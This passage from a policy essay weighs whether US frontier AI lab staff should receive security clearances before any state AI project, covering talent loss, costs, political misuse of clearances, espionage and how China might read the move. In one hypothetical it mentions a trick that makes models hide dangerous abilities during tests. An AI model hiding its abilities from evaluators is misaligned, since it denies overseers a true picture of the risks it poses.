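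*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) controlled better for other causes by comparing ethnically Chinese students with other students over the same years. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay. Both effects sent people mainly to other English-speaking countries, such as Britain, rather than to China. If AI labs follow the same pattern, they will lose more people who never come than people who leave, so counting departures will miss most of the loss.

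The most useful figure on AI researchers is reassuring. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found in 2025 that 87 of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who had worked at US institutions in 2019 still did. That is a loss of about 2% a year, over a period that includes all of the China Initiative's busiest years. Labs lose people to each other at a much higher rate. But the sample is small, and the data end before the government cut foreign staff off from two of Anthropic's models.

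Later statements of intent to leave should be read with the same caution. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* polled its readers, and about 75% of the more than 1,600 scientists who replied said they were considering leaving the United States because of the Trump administration's disruption of research. Anyone could answer, and considering a move doesn't commit a person to making it. There seems to be no public count yet of researchers who left the labs because of the June 2026 lockout.

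This evidence suggests that voluntary vetting of citizens would drive very few people abroad. A rule that permanently barred foreign staff from their own work would probably drive out more, because even those who felt welcome might leave to continue their research.

### Qian Xuesen

The standard warning about losing talent through clearances is the case of Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who came to the United States from China to study in 1935 and later helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. During the Second World War he held a US clearance and worked on secret military projects while still a Chinese citizen. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers.

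In June 1950 the government revoked Qian's clearance, after the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. He denied it. Unable to do much of his work, he decided to go back to China, but the government refused to let him leave. It detained him for about two weeks and restricted his movements for five years. It let him go in 1955, while it was negotiating for the release of American airmen held in China. He went on to lead the Chinese missile program. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep him, called the affair the stupidest thing the country ever did.

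The case shows that losing one person can matter enormously, but not how often this happens. People remember it because the outcome was so bad, and plenty of other scientists who lost their clearances in those years did not go on to build missiles. It is also hard to say how much later China would have had its missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and advisers in the late 1950s.

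People who cite Qian's story in the debate about pre-clearing tend to overlook that the government trusted him for years, then changed its mind based on old and disputed evidence. Vetting a thousand researchers early would produce some refusals and, later, some revocations, years before there was any secret to keep from those people. Each refusal or revocation would give a talented person a new reason to leave.

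### Clearing people or only planning for them

Supporters of early action have a good answer, which is that the exclusions come from the secrecy rather than the preparation. If the government classified frontier AI work with no plan, officials would find it simplest on the first day to admit only cleared citizens. With a year to prepare, they could decide which work needs to be secret, which foreign researchers the project can't do without, and what those researchers may see.

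This is right, and the two weeks when Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to Mythos 5 are good evidence for it. A written policy could have exempted them from the start. Just Security notes that companies handling controlled technology have managed foreign staff for decades with "technology control plans", which record who may see what and under what conditions. Arms export rules already let some companies judge foreign employees by their actual contacts with risky countries rather than by nationality alone. Neither arrangement would let anyone read classified information, but both show that officials can do better than a blanket ban when they have time to think.

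However, almost nothing in this reply requires clearing anybody. An agency head could decide now which exceptions to the 1995 order she would approve. Labs could plan how to keep secret results separate from ordinary research, so that a foreign engineer could keep improving the training code after the government classified the model's results. They could also help foreign staff toward citizenship, which takes far longer than any clearance. The law offers a faster route to people who make an extraordinary contribution to national security, but limits it to five people a year.

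Limited Access Authorizations can't be granted in advance, because each one must be tied to a specific contract and specific information. Pre-clearing citizens is meant to keep research teams together, but it might make these authorizations harder to get. The rule allows one only if no suitable citizen is readily available, so officials could point to a lab's 200 cleared engineers as a reason to refuse one for an Iranian colleague.

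The reply does support early clearance for one group, citizens with close family in China, Russia or similar countries. They would be the last to return to work after a sudden decision to nationalize or classify AI development, and starting early would give them time to explain their circumstances, contest a refusal and try again.

### Voluntary and compulsory vetting

Those citizens should be free to decline vetting, because they also have the most to lose. Later questionnaires ask whether the government has ever refused the applicant a clearance, so anyone refused early would have to disclose it when applying for any job that requires one. A researcher who expects a difficult case might reasonably wait to see whether they ever need a clearance.

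Voluntary vetting can become compulsory in practice. Under the UK government's *SC* guidance, applicants may withdraw at any time, but doing so may affect their ability to do the job. If a lab gave its best projects to staff who had volunteered, the rest would feel pressure to volunteer too, but foreign nationals couldn't.

A lab that made clearance a condition of employment would turn away a large part of the field and could also break the law. US employers generally may not prefer citizens over refugees and many permanent residents unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The possibility of nationalization in 2028 does not meet that exception.

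Making vetting compulsory would also raise the program's cost. The estimate of $21 million for vetting 1,000 people over two years left out resignations. If 1% of them quit, and each departure cost the lab a year's work worth $1 million, the total would rise to $31 million. Assuming a 10% chance that the clearances are needed and that 64% of the list is still useful, the time saved would have to be worth about $484 million to justify the program, up from $328 million. Pre-clearing would still be worth the cost if the government would otherwise use the ordinary queue with no warning, but no longer if it would otherwise give three months' notice. A voluntary program for a few dozen people would avoid most of the loss from resignations, since anyone who objected could decline.

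## Would preparing for a takeover make one more likely?

Preparing for a takeover would probably make one somewhat more likely, though it would do more to encourage narrow secrecy rules than outright nationalization. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, but Winter and Bullock (2026) take the worry seriously in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They compare it to giving regulators a hammer and finding that they start to imagine nails.

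Even a small increase in the chance of a takeover could determine whether preparing is worthwhile, because a takeover would have much larger consequences than any vetting program. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, and preparing for one raises it to 11%. Someone who expects a takeover to do harm should support preparing only if it makes the takeover at least 9% less harmful, since 1 − 10/11 is about 0.09. If preparing raised the chance to 15%, it would have to remove a third of the harm. Someone who would welcome a state project should count the extra chance as a benefit.

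Cleared staff could plausibly remove 9% of the harm, if they included the people who check models for dangerous behavior and the government would otherwise have kept those people out for eight months. It's hard to believe they would remove a third, especially if a government in a hurry could have cleared the same people in two or three months.

### A ready workforce

A lab whose staff already hold clearances is easier to take over, because the work needn't stop. But for full nationalization this advantage is small. A president willing to fight over companies worth trillions of dollars probably wouldn't give up because some engineers would be idle for two months. The delay might matter more if a Chinese lab were close behind. Even then, Congress could do what it did in 1946, when it let Manhattan Project staff keep their access while the FBI completed their background checks.

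The time saved by vetting staff early matters more for a narrow rule than for a full takeover. If a lab's 40 cryptographers already held clearances, an official could require clearances for their jobs immediately without interrupting their work. The lab would have less reason to object, and the official would have less reason to ask whether the rule was necessary.

So far, a lack of preparation hasn't deterred officials much. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026 with about 90 minutes' notice, and the NSA drafted its cryptography proposals without first setting up a program to clear the researchers. But the June restrictions ended within three weeks, and they might well have lasted longer if they had done less harm.

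### Who would want to use it?

Agencies already want more from the labs than they have. In Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, says "We want access to all the models". He was talking about using and testing models, not running labs, and the June 2026 executive order that the NSA was helping to carry out forbids a compulsory licensing scheme. Still, pre-clearing lab staff would hardly create a desire for access that is already this strong.

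DCSA, the agency that does the vetting, has less to gain. Vetting 1,000 people would bring it about $7 million in fees over two years and lengthen a queue that it is under pressure to shorten. But the private firms that Harris and Harris want to run the checks might lobby for longer lists of people to vet, since they would presumably earn more from them.

The labs are probably the bigger concern. A lab with several hundred cleared staff would have a good reason to seek classified work, and each contract could bring more of its research under government secrecy. State control could then grow greatly without anyone deciding on a takeover.

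Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who joined OpenAI in 2026, sees a similar drift in how the government tests new models. He worries most that testing is moving from civilian standards bodies to the national security agencies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Cleared lab staff would make that move easier, because the lab and the testers could keep their whole exchange secret. But cleared staff could also challenge a secret test result that their uncleared colleagues would never see.

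### From a short list to a long one

A program that starts with 30 people might grow. Suppose the NSA briefs one cleared researcher on a secret method of attack, and she uses it to fix a weakness in her lab's model. Her notes, and perhaps her code, now contain government secrets, so the colleagues who maintain that code need clearances too. Officials call this derivative classification, and it requires no new law and no decision to classify the lab's own discoveries. But clearing researchers doesn't set off this spread unless the government also shares secrets with them.

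The list could also grow because requiring a clearance is a convenient way to decide whom to trust. Managers may start requiring one for every sensitive project, or nervous officials for the whole lab, because that is the simplest rule. A large pre-clearing program would also need the president to loosen the federal limits on how many people may be cleared, which would remove the main check on the program's growth.

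### SentinelOne

A government that grants clearances can also take them away. Chris Krebs ran the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in President Trump's first term and refused to support the false claim that Joe Biden stole the 2020 election. In April 2025, when Krebs was a senior executive at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, Trump signed *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, a memorandum ordering agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. Trump also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne", while officials reviewed whether those clearances served the national interest.

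Trump accused Krebs of censorship and of wrongly denying that the election was rigged, but he accused no one else at SentinelOne. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a similar order from the same month against Miles Taylor, another critic who had served in Trump's first administration. That order suspended clearances held by Taylor's associates, including people at the University of Pennsylvania.

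So a president can suspend people's clearances because of who they work with. The pressure may have worked. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne a week later, and Insurance Journal's *Cybersecurity Industry Falls Silent as Trump Turns Ire on SentinelOne* (2025) reported that the rest of the industry had gone mostly quiet.

But SentinelOne had little at stake in the clearances. It said fewer than 10 of its employees held one, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Trump also ordered a review of Krebs's time in government, which may have mattered more to Krebs than anyone's clearance. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a president could get from a lab with 1,000 cleared staff who couldn't work without their clearances.

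Courts offer some protection. In 2025 federal judges struck down orders that targeted four law firms and, among other things, suspended their lawyers' clearances. But nobody has a right to a clearance, judges usually defer to the executive in individual cases, and a suspension can cause harm long before a judge rules.

Most of the government's power over a lab would come from classifying its work, rather than from clearing its staff in advance. While the work is open, a president who suspends the staff's clearances stops nobody from working. Once the work is secret, the same order could halt the lab's research for as long as the review takes, even if the staff had received their clearances only the week before. Pre-clearing does give the government some of this power early, because a researcher who wants to keep her clearance may avoid criticizing the administration years before she needs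 it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without acting on anyone's security clearance. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and it refused. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

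Judges have disagreed about whether the Pentagon acted lawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

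The dispute is good evidence that officials will use security powers in an argument over contract terms, and that a lab can refuse them and survive. It is weaker evidence about clearances, because the Pentagon acted against a product whose maker had lawyers and plenty of other customers. An engineer who loses a clearance her job depends on is in a much worse position.

Meanwhile, the NSA obtained exceptions and kept experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model, Defense One notes. Researchers the government couldn't replace might have some of the same protection. But their less famous colleagues wouldn't, and a government that can already pressure a company in several ways could then pressure those colleagues individually.

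### What cleared researchers may say

Before seeing classified information, a cleared person has to sign a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life. Someone with access to compartmented intelligence must also let officials review anything they write that relates to it before they publish. Both duties come with access, so a pre-cleared researcher who has seen nothing secret can publish as freely as before.

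A cleared employee's first classified briefing can limit what she is free to publish. Suppose an agency tells her about a trick that makes models hide dangerous abilities during tests, and a year later her own team discovers the same trick. She may have to ask officials for permission to publish it, while an uncleared rival could post it online immediately.

If the government then classified her team's research, she couldn't legally warn the public or most outside scientists, and she could go to prison for telling a newspaper. She could still go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they might not have anyone who understood the problem.

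Whistleblower laws offer limited help. Winter and Bullock point out that California's frontier AI law protects disclosures about catastrophic risks only when they come from employees responsible for dealing with those risks. They support a Senate bill from Chuck Grassley, a Republican, that would protect anyone who tells an appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The bill would not protect a cleared researcher who told the public instead.

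Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends better channels for raising concerns inside a state project. Technical staff would have a formal way to dissent, through a representative who could keep them anonymous. The law might also protect anyone who disclosed information in the reasonable belief that this would make a catastrophe less likely. These channels would be useful for dangers that the project's leaders didn't know about, but much less useful for dangers they had knowingly accepted.

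### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock respond to this kind of worry by arguing that waiting is also a choice. Governments take years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of sharing information and write flexible laws. If they start only once the danger is unmistakable, they will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Winter and Bullock think this should persuade even people who dread a new Manhattan Project, because officials with good alternatives are less likely to seize control in a panic.

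They would spend almost without limit on preparation, because they think even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. By that standard, about $7 million in government fees to clear 1,000 people is trivial. But they also say the measures they favor would barely burden AI companies and innovation. Those measures don't include clearing lab staff in advance, although they do suggest a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies.

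Whether pre-clearing would meet their condition depends on how many people are on the list and whether they can refuse. Twenty hours of forms, interviews and training over two years is about 0.5% of a person's working time, so pre-clearing a few dozen volunteers would barely affect a lab. A compulsory program for the whole staff would not meet the condition, because some people would leave and the foreign employees couldn't take part.

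The point about long lead times doesn't apply very well to personal clearances, because a government that hurried could probably clear a lab's staff in a few months. It is much more persuasive for facility clearances, secure computing and rules that let foreign researchers keep working, which could all take longer.

Another concern is that pre-clearing is closer to the measures that make a government better at threatening its citizens as well as protecting them. Winter and Bullock distinguish these from measures such as testing models well, which help a government protect its citizens without making it much better at threatening them. They left broader emergency powers off their list because those powers do both. They thought the Pentagon appeared to be abusing its powers against Anthropic, but that in a real emergency one might want it to have exactly those powers.

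Security clearances help a state keep secrets from spies, but they also give it something to take away from critics. Winter and Bullock rely mainly on oversight by Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies, which offers little protection when the president is the one suspending clearances.

### Vetting against spies

Foreign spies are a reason to vet lab staff even if no takeover comes. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room (Justice Department, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026).

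Prosecutors also say he had been exchanging messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project there (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). These are still allegations, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code.

Pre-clearing wouldn't have caught Alfozan because, as a Saudi citizen, he would never have been on the list. The same is true of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom the Justice Department charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets from Google. A company could have vetted both men, though it might not have found Alfozan's private messages. OpenAI discovered the recorder about two days after Alfozan allegedly installed it, which suggests that room searches can matter as much as background checks.

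DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers drew a similar lesson and called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Labs can impose these controls without government help, and they have started to. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles in its offices, while Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that watch its staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs, and that hostile states might pressure staff after they join.

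AI labs already hire former intelligence officers, so government vetting would add less. These hires also bring the labs closer to the intelligence agencies, since the officers keep their contacts and some presumably keep their clearances. If such ties make a takeover more likely, the likelihood is already rising without a program to clear staff in advance.

The government can still check things that a company can't, such as whether an applicant's name appears in intelligence files. These checks could easily be worth the money. If the theft of a major breakthrough would cost the country $10 billion, a $21 million program would pay for itself by cutting the chance of theft by about 0.2 percentage points. But agencies may already help willing labs vet their staff without giving anyone a clearance, so the risk of espionage is a good reason to vet lab staff but a weak reason to give them clearances.

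### Should safety researchers get clearances early?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have a particular reason to care who is vetted, because if a state project began in secret, the researchers most likely to notice a dangerous model might be outside it.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in April 2025, the leading lab's contract with the Pentagon requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance within two months. The government speeds up the process, and most employees get theirs in time. But officials or managers sideline or fire some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who they fear might become whistleblowers. Losing them hardly slows the lab because AI does so much of the research by then. One spy remains and keeps sending secrets to Beijing.

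The scenario is a forecast in story form, so it isn't evidence that this would happen. Its details also give little support for early clearances as a remedy. The staff have two months to comply and the clearances come through quickly, so an early clearance would save most of them little or no time. The safety sympathizers lose their places because somebody in charge doesn't want them there. That person could suspend a researcher's existing clearance or, more simply, decide that she had no need to know.

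Early clearance might still help a little. The government generally has to give reasons and consider a reply when it revokes someone's clearance, which takes more effort than never starting the paperwork. If the project began in a rush, its managers would probably start with people who already had clearance. If those people were all weapons and hacking specialists, the safety researchers might arrive after the main decisions had been made.

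Few people seem to have made this case publicly. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, with a plan for a state project with its own safety and alignment team and a board of technical experts that could block the training of new models. Anyone who wants good people in those jobs has a reason to get them cleared early. But Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a state project would be a good idea.

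Opposition to such a project is easier to find. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the West's efforts would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. Ball warned that a government monopoly on AI could lead to what a 24/7 Wall St. headline called "very scary outcomes". Winter and Bullock say the danger that governments might use AI to entrench themselves should seriously limit the powers we give them. These arguments concern control of AI, not clearances, but anyone who accepts them should be wary of a program that makes a secret project easier to staff.

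The two groups disagree largely about how much safety researchers could achieve inside a state project. If the researchers could stop a dangerous training run, their presence might easily make the project 9% less harmful, which would be enough to justify raising its likelihood from 10% to 11%. If they could only write memos that nobody outside was allowed to read, their presence might improve the project's reputation more than its safety.

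Vetting only safety researchers would answer much of the objection that preparing for a takeover makes one more likely. Twenty people who know how to test a model can't run a lab, so clearing them would barely make a takeover easier, and it might make one safer. But researchers who have seen secrets can't speak freely about them, so it would be a mistake to clear and brief all of the field's best critics.

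## Would rivals see it as preparation for a race?

Clearing AI staff early could also alarm foreign governments, above all China's. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that hundreds of American AI researchers are applying for clearances even though they do no classified work. Its analysts conclude that Washington is about to start a secret state project. Beijing then puts more money and chips into its own labs, steals more from American ones, or sabotages them before the project can gain a lead.

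The objection holds only if all of those steps happen and Beijing does something it wouldn't have done anyway. China already competes hard in AI, and American officials already complain about its spying, so only extra effort prompted by the vetting counts against pre-clearing. Nobody seems to have recorded how a government reacts when a rival starts vetting its own AI researchers, so most of the evidence is analogy, usually with nuclear weapons.

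### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. One state takes a precaution, and its rival, unable to tell whether it is defensive, responds with its own, which worries the first state. Both can end up less safe even if neither wanted a fight. Missile defense is the usual example. Shooting down incoming missiles harms nobody, but a country that can do it has less to fear from retaliation if it strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit such systems in 1972, partly for this reason.

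In a 1978 article, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending, and when defensive preparations look the same as offensive ones. AI meets the second condition. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), a collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work identically, so telling them apart would mean prying into a country's military and economic secrets. Clearances are just as ambiguous, because an engineer would fill in the same form for a Top Secret clearance whether her job was to protect model weights from thieves or to build a cyberweapon.

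In the same collection, Karl Mueller adds that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not those beliefs are right. A government that fears an attack on its labs can protect them, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival, for instance by letting it see more of what the labs are doing. Vetting staff is one way to protect the labs, but it doesn't reassure the rival.

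### How much would vetting tell Beijing?

An action reveals a government's plans to a rival only if the rival notices it and a government with different plans would be less likely to take it. An action that requires a large sacrifice reveals more, because a government that wasn't serious wouldn't make that sacrifice.

Pre-clearing is a weak signal by these standards. About $7 million in fees for 1,000 people wouldn't deter an administration that wasn't planning a project, and it would still have an obvious reason to vet lab staff, especially after the bugging case at OpenAI.

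Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the details matter. Suppose Beijing starts by putting the chance of a secret American state project at 20%. All the probabilities here are invented:

| What Beijing discovers | Chance of this if a project is planned | Chance if none is planned | Beijing's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies help labs vet staff, without clearances | 90% | 80% | 22% |
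| A few dozen people at each lab get clearances | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Whole labs get clearances, under an order that mentions a national project | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Leading researchers move to a guarded site and stop publishing | 60% | 1% | 94% |

For the few dozen clearances, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27.

Clearing whole labs would look much worse to rivals mainly because the president would probably have to amend the 1995 order on clearances first. Beijing would learn far more from a published amendment that mentioned a national AI project than from the clearances themselves. A secret directive would attract less attention at first, but thousands of people would have to keep it secret, and it would look more sinister if it leaked.

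### What could Beijing observe?

Beijing could probably observe most of a large vetting program. Investigators interview applicants' friends and former colleagues, applicants tell others about the process, and some people mention their clearances on public job profiles.

Chinese intelligence might also steal the files. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background investigation records on about 21.5 million people, and officials linked the hackers to China. A similar theft would give Beijing the names of the researchers a lab can't do without and details of their debts and foreign relatives. Beijing could use this information to recruit spies or blackmail people, whatever it concluded about a state project. The theft might also put researchers in physical danger. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, urged the United States to prepare for assassination attempts on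 leading AI researchers (Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*).

Secrecy about the research would probably reveal more than vetting. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that this was a sign of a secret weapons program. But Soviet spies had already reported on the Allied bomb effort, and Stalin made a Soviet bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. If AI follows the same pattern, a demonstrated weapon will do far more to make rivals race than a hint of a project. This is only one case, though, and in 1942 the Soviet Union was fighting for its survival and had little to spare for a bomb.

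### Signals already sent

Beijing could suspect an American AI project without seeing any clearance records, because parts of the US government have publicly called for one. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to build AGI. According to Nusca (2025), in *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI*, policymakers were considering a large state-funded effort by March 2025, and the administration had announced Stargate, a $500 billion investment in AI infrastructure. The commission can't start a project itself, and Congress hasn't started one, but an official body's public call for a race is strong evidence of intent.

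The signals in 2026 were stronger still. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the June memorandum that offered labs help with personnel vetting also directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. In October, President Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under his intelligence director. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA, which has reportedly used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

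According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already take the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values override its security demands. The article doesn't name the analysts, so it's hard to tell how influential they are. But if they are at all typical, a few dozen clearances would add little to what Beijing already believes. Someone who started with an 80% estimate, rather than 20%, would move to about 86% after learning of the clearances.

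The same events also support a calmer reading. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, thinks the June memorandum shows a government learning to manage its dependence on technology it can't replicate. A Chinese analyst who agreed would expect more contracts and clearances, but no takeover.

### Would it invite sabotage?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most developed argument that an American project would provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, while a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They conclude that rivals, in danger either way, would disable the project before it succeeded.

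Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks. A rival would begin with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with training data. If that failed, it could openly hack data centers or their power supplies, and finally bomb them. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They hope that fear of sabotage will stop states from seeking dominance. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with no human researchers involved.

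"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a Manhattan Project for AI but supports vetting staff. It says that such a project in the desert "would inevitably raise alarm" in China. It also opposes making the labs secure enough to keep out a superpower, arguing that this would mean removing the many researchers who are Chinese nationals or couldn't get a clearance, and moving everyone else to an isolated site. It argues that this would drive talent abroad and raise the risk of escalation. But it recommends that the government help AI companies vet job applicants thoroughly and change the laws that prevent strict background checks. People who cite the paper against all vetting are therefore misreading it, though it does count against a clearance rule that removes foreign staff from the labs.

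Hendrycks and Khoja's later defense of the argument, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), makes the line less clear by saying that a state that hardens its AI development while refusing transparency and negotiation would confirm its hostile intentions. Vetting is a mild form of hardening, because it makes insiders harder to recruit. If it worked very well, it would block one of the more covert kinds of sabotage and leave rivals with the more conspicuous ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if labs could resist both hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. But clearances do little against hackers, so vetting alone wouldn't bring anyone close to that point.

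Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by abandoning a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on defenses and steer it away from the riskiest methods. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and he and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. The reply is that AI doing its own research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one.

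The criticism that matters most for vetting is that rivals can't see each other's progress. Arnold, who elsewhere proposes military-grade secrecy for the riskiest models, makes this case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise calls the proposed red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it.

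If the critics are right, Beijing is less likely to know when to strike, but it might pay more attention to what it can see. Analysts who can't inspect a training run may count clearances, canceled conference trips and missing papers instead, and may read too much into them. Hendrycks and Khoja would address this with inspections and regular talks about what each side considers unacceptable.

### China's controls on its own AI staff

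China has imposed much harsher controls on its AI staff than pre-clearing would impose. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. By May 2026 people doing important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Beijing had previously applied such limits mostly to executives of state-owned companies and scientists in sensitive fields.

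Since July, China has restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*). Under new border rules that took effect on September 15, officials can stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

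Later that month Bloomberg reported that officials had extended the travel approvals to some families. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, says the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need permission even for short trips. The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and it's unclear how many families it covers. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, adds that Beijing plans to lengthen the list. It says officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta's $2 billion deal for Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots. Beijing blocked that deal in April.

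Even with these controls, China's labs remain in private hands. The Cairo Review describes the system as "state steering", in which officials guide companies through licenses, government purchases, access to computing and party channels. It argues that Beijing could lose the engineers and the commercial energy that make the labs useful if it took them over. It also lists what might change Beijing's mind. Perhaps the most important item is evidence that an American lab has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and the list doesn't include staff vetting.

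Foreign reactions to China's travel limits are the closest we have to direct evidence of how outsiders see controls on AI staff. So far, commentators have mostly seen the limits as protection. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) said the May limits were "of course" meant to protect trade secrets. Trivium, a consultancy, thought the border rules showed how serious China was about stopping the transfer of key technology. If people see confiscating passports as protection, they should find background checks on volunteers fairly unremarkable.

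But commentators don't plan for war, and American officials seem to have said little in public about the travel limits. They are much quicker to see a threat in Chinese AI more generally. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. Beall recalls watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech from the Pentagon in 2018 and spotting a popular book about machine learning on the shelf behind him. He says the Pentagon's leaders took it as "a very clear sign" of the stakes. If American officials could conclude that much from a book, Chinese officials could certainly draw conclusions from a thousand clearance applications.

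### Could vetting calm the race?

Better security could also slow a race down. A lab that expects a rival to steal its newest model within weeks gains little by pausing to test it, because the rival may skip the tests. If the lab can keep its secrets, it can use part of its lead to work on safety.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something similar for whole countries. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. They take the idea from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could survive a first strike gave each side less reason to launch in a panic. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also favors resilience, but pairs it with mutual restraint and assurances.

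Security that reassures the leading country may frighten one that is behind. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting the best models. China is much closer to the frontier, so it has less reason to despair. Vetting would probably do little to reassure the leader or frighten its rivals, since clearances wouldn't keep out hackers.

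Supporters could also argue that vetted staff would be useful if the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centers. Inspectors would need to understand training runs, and governments would want to trust them with secrets. But an American clearance would reassure only the American government. China might well treat a cleared inspector as a spy, and it could cite the 1999 newspaper reports that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

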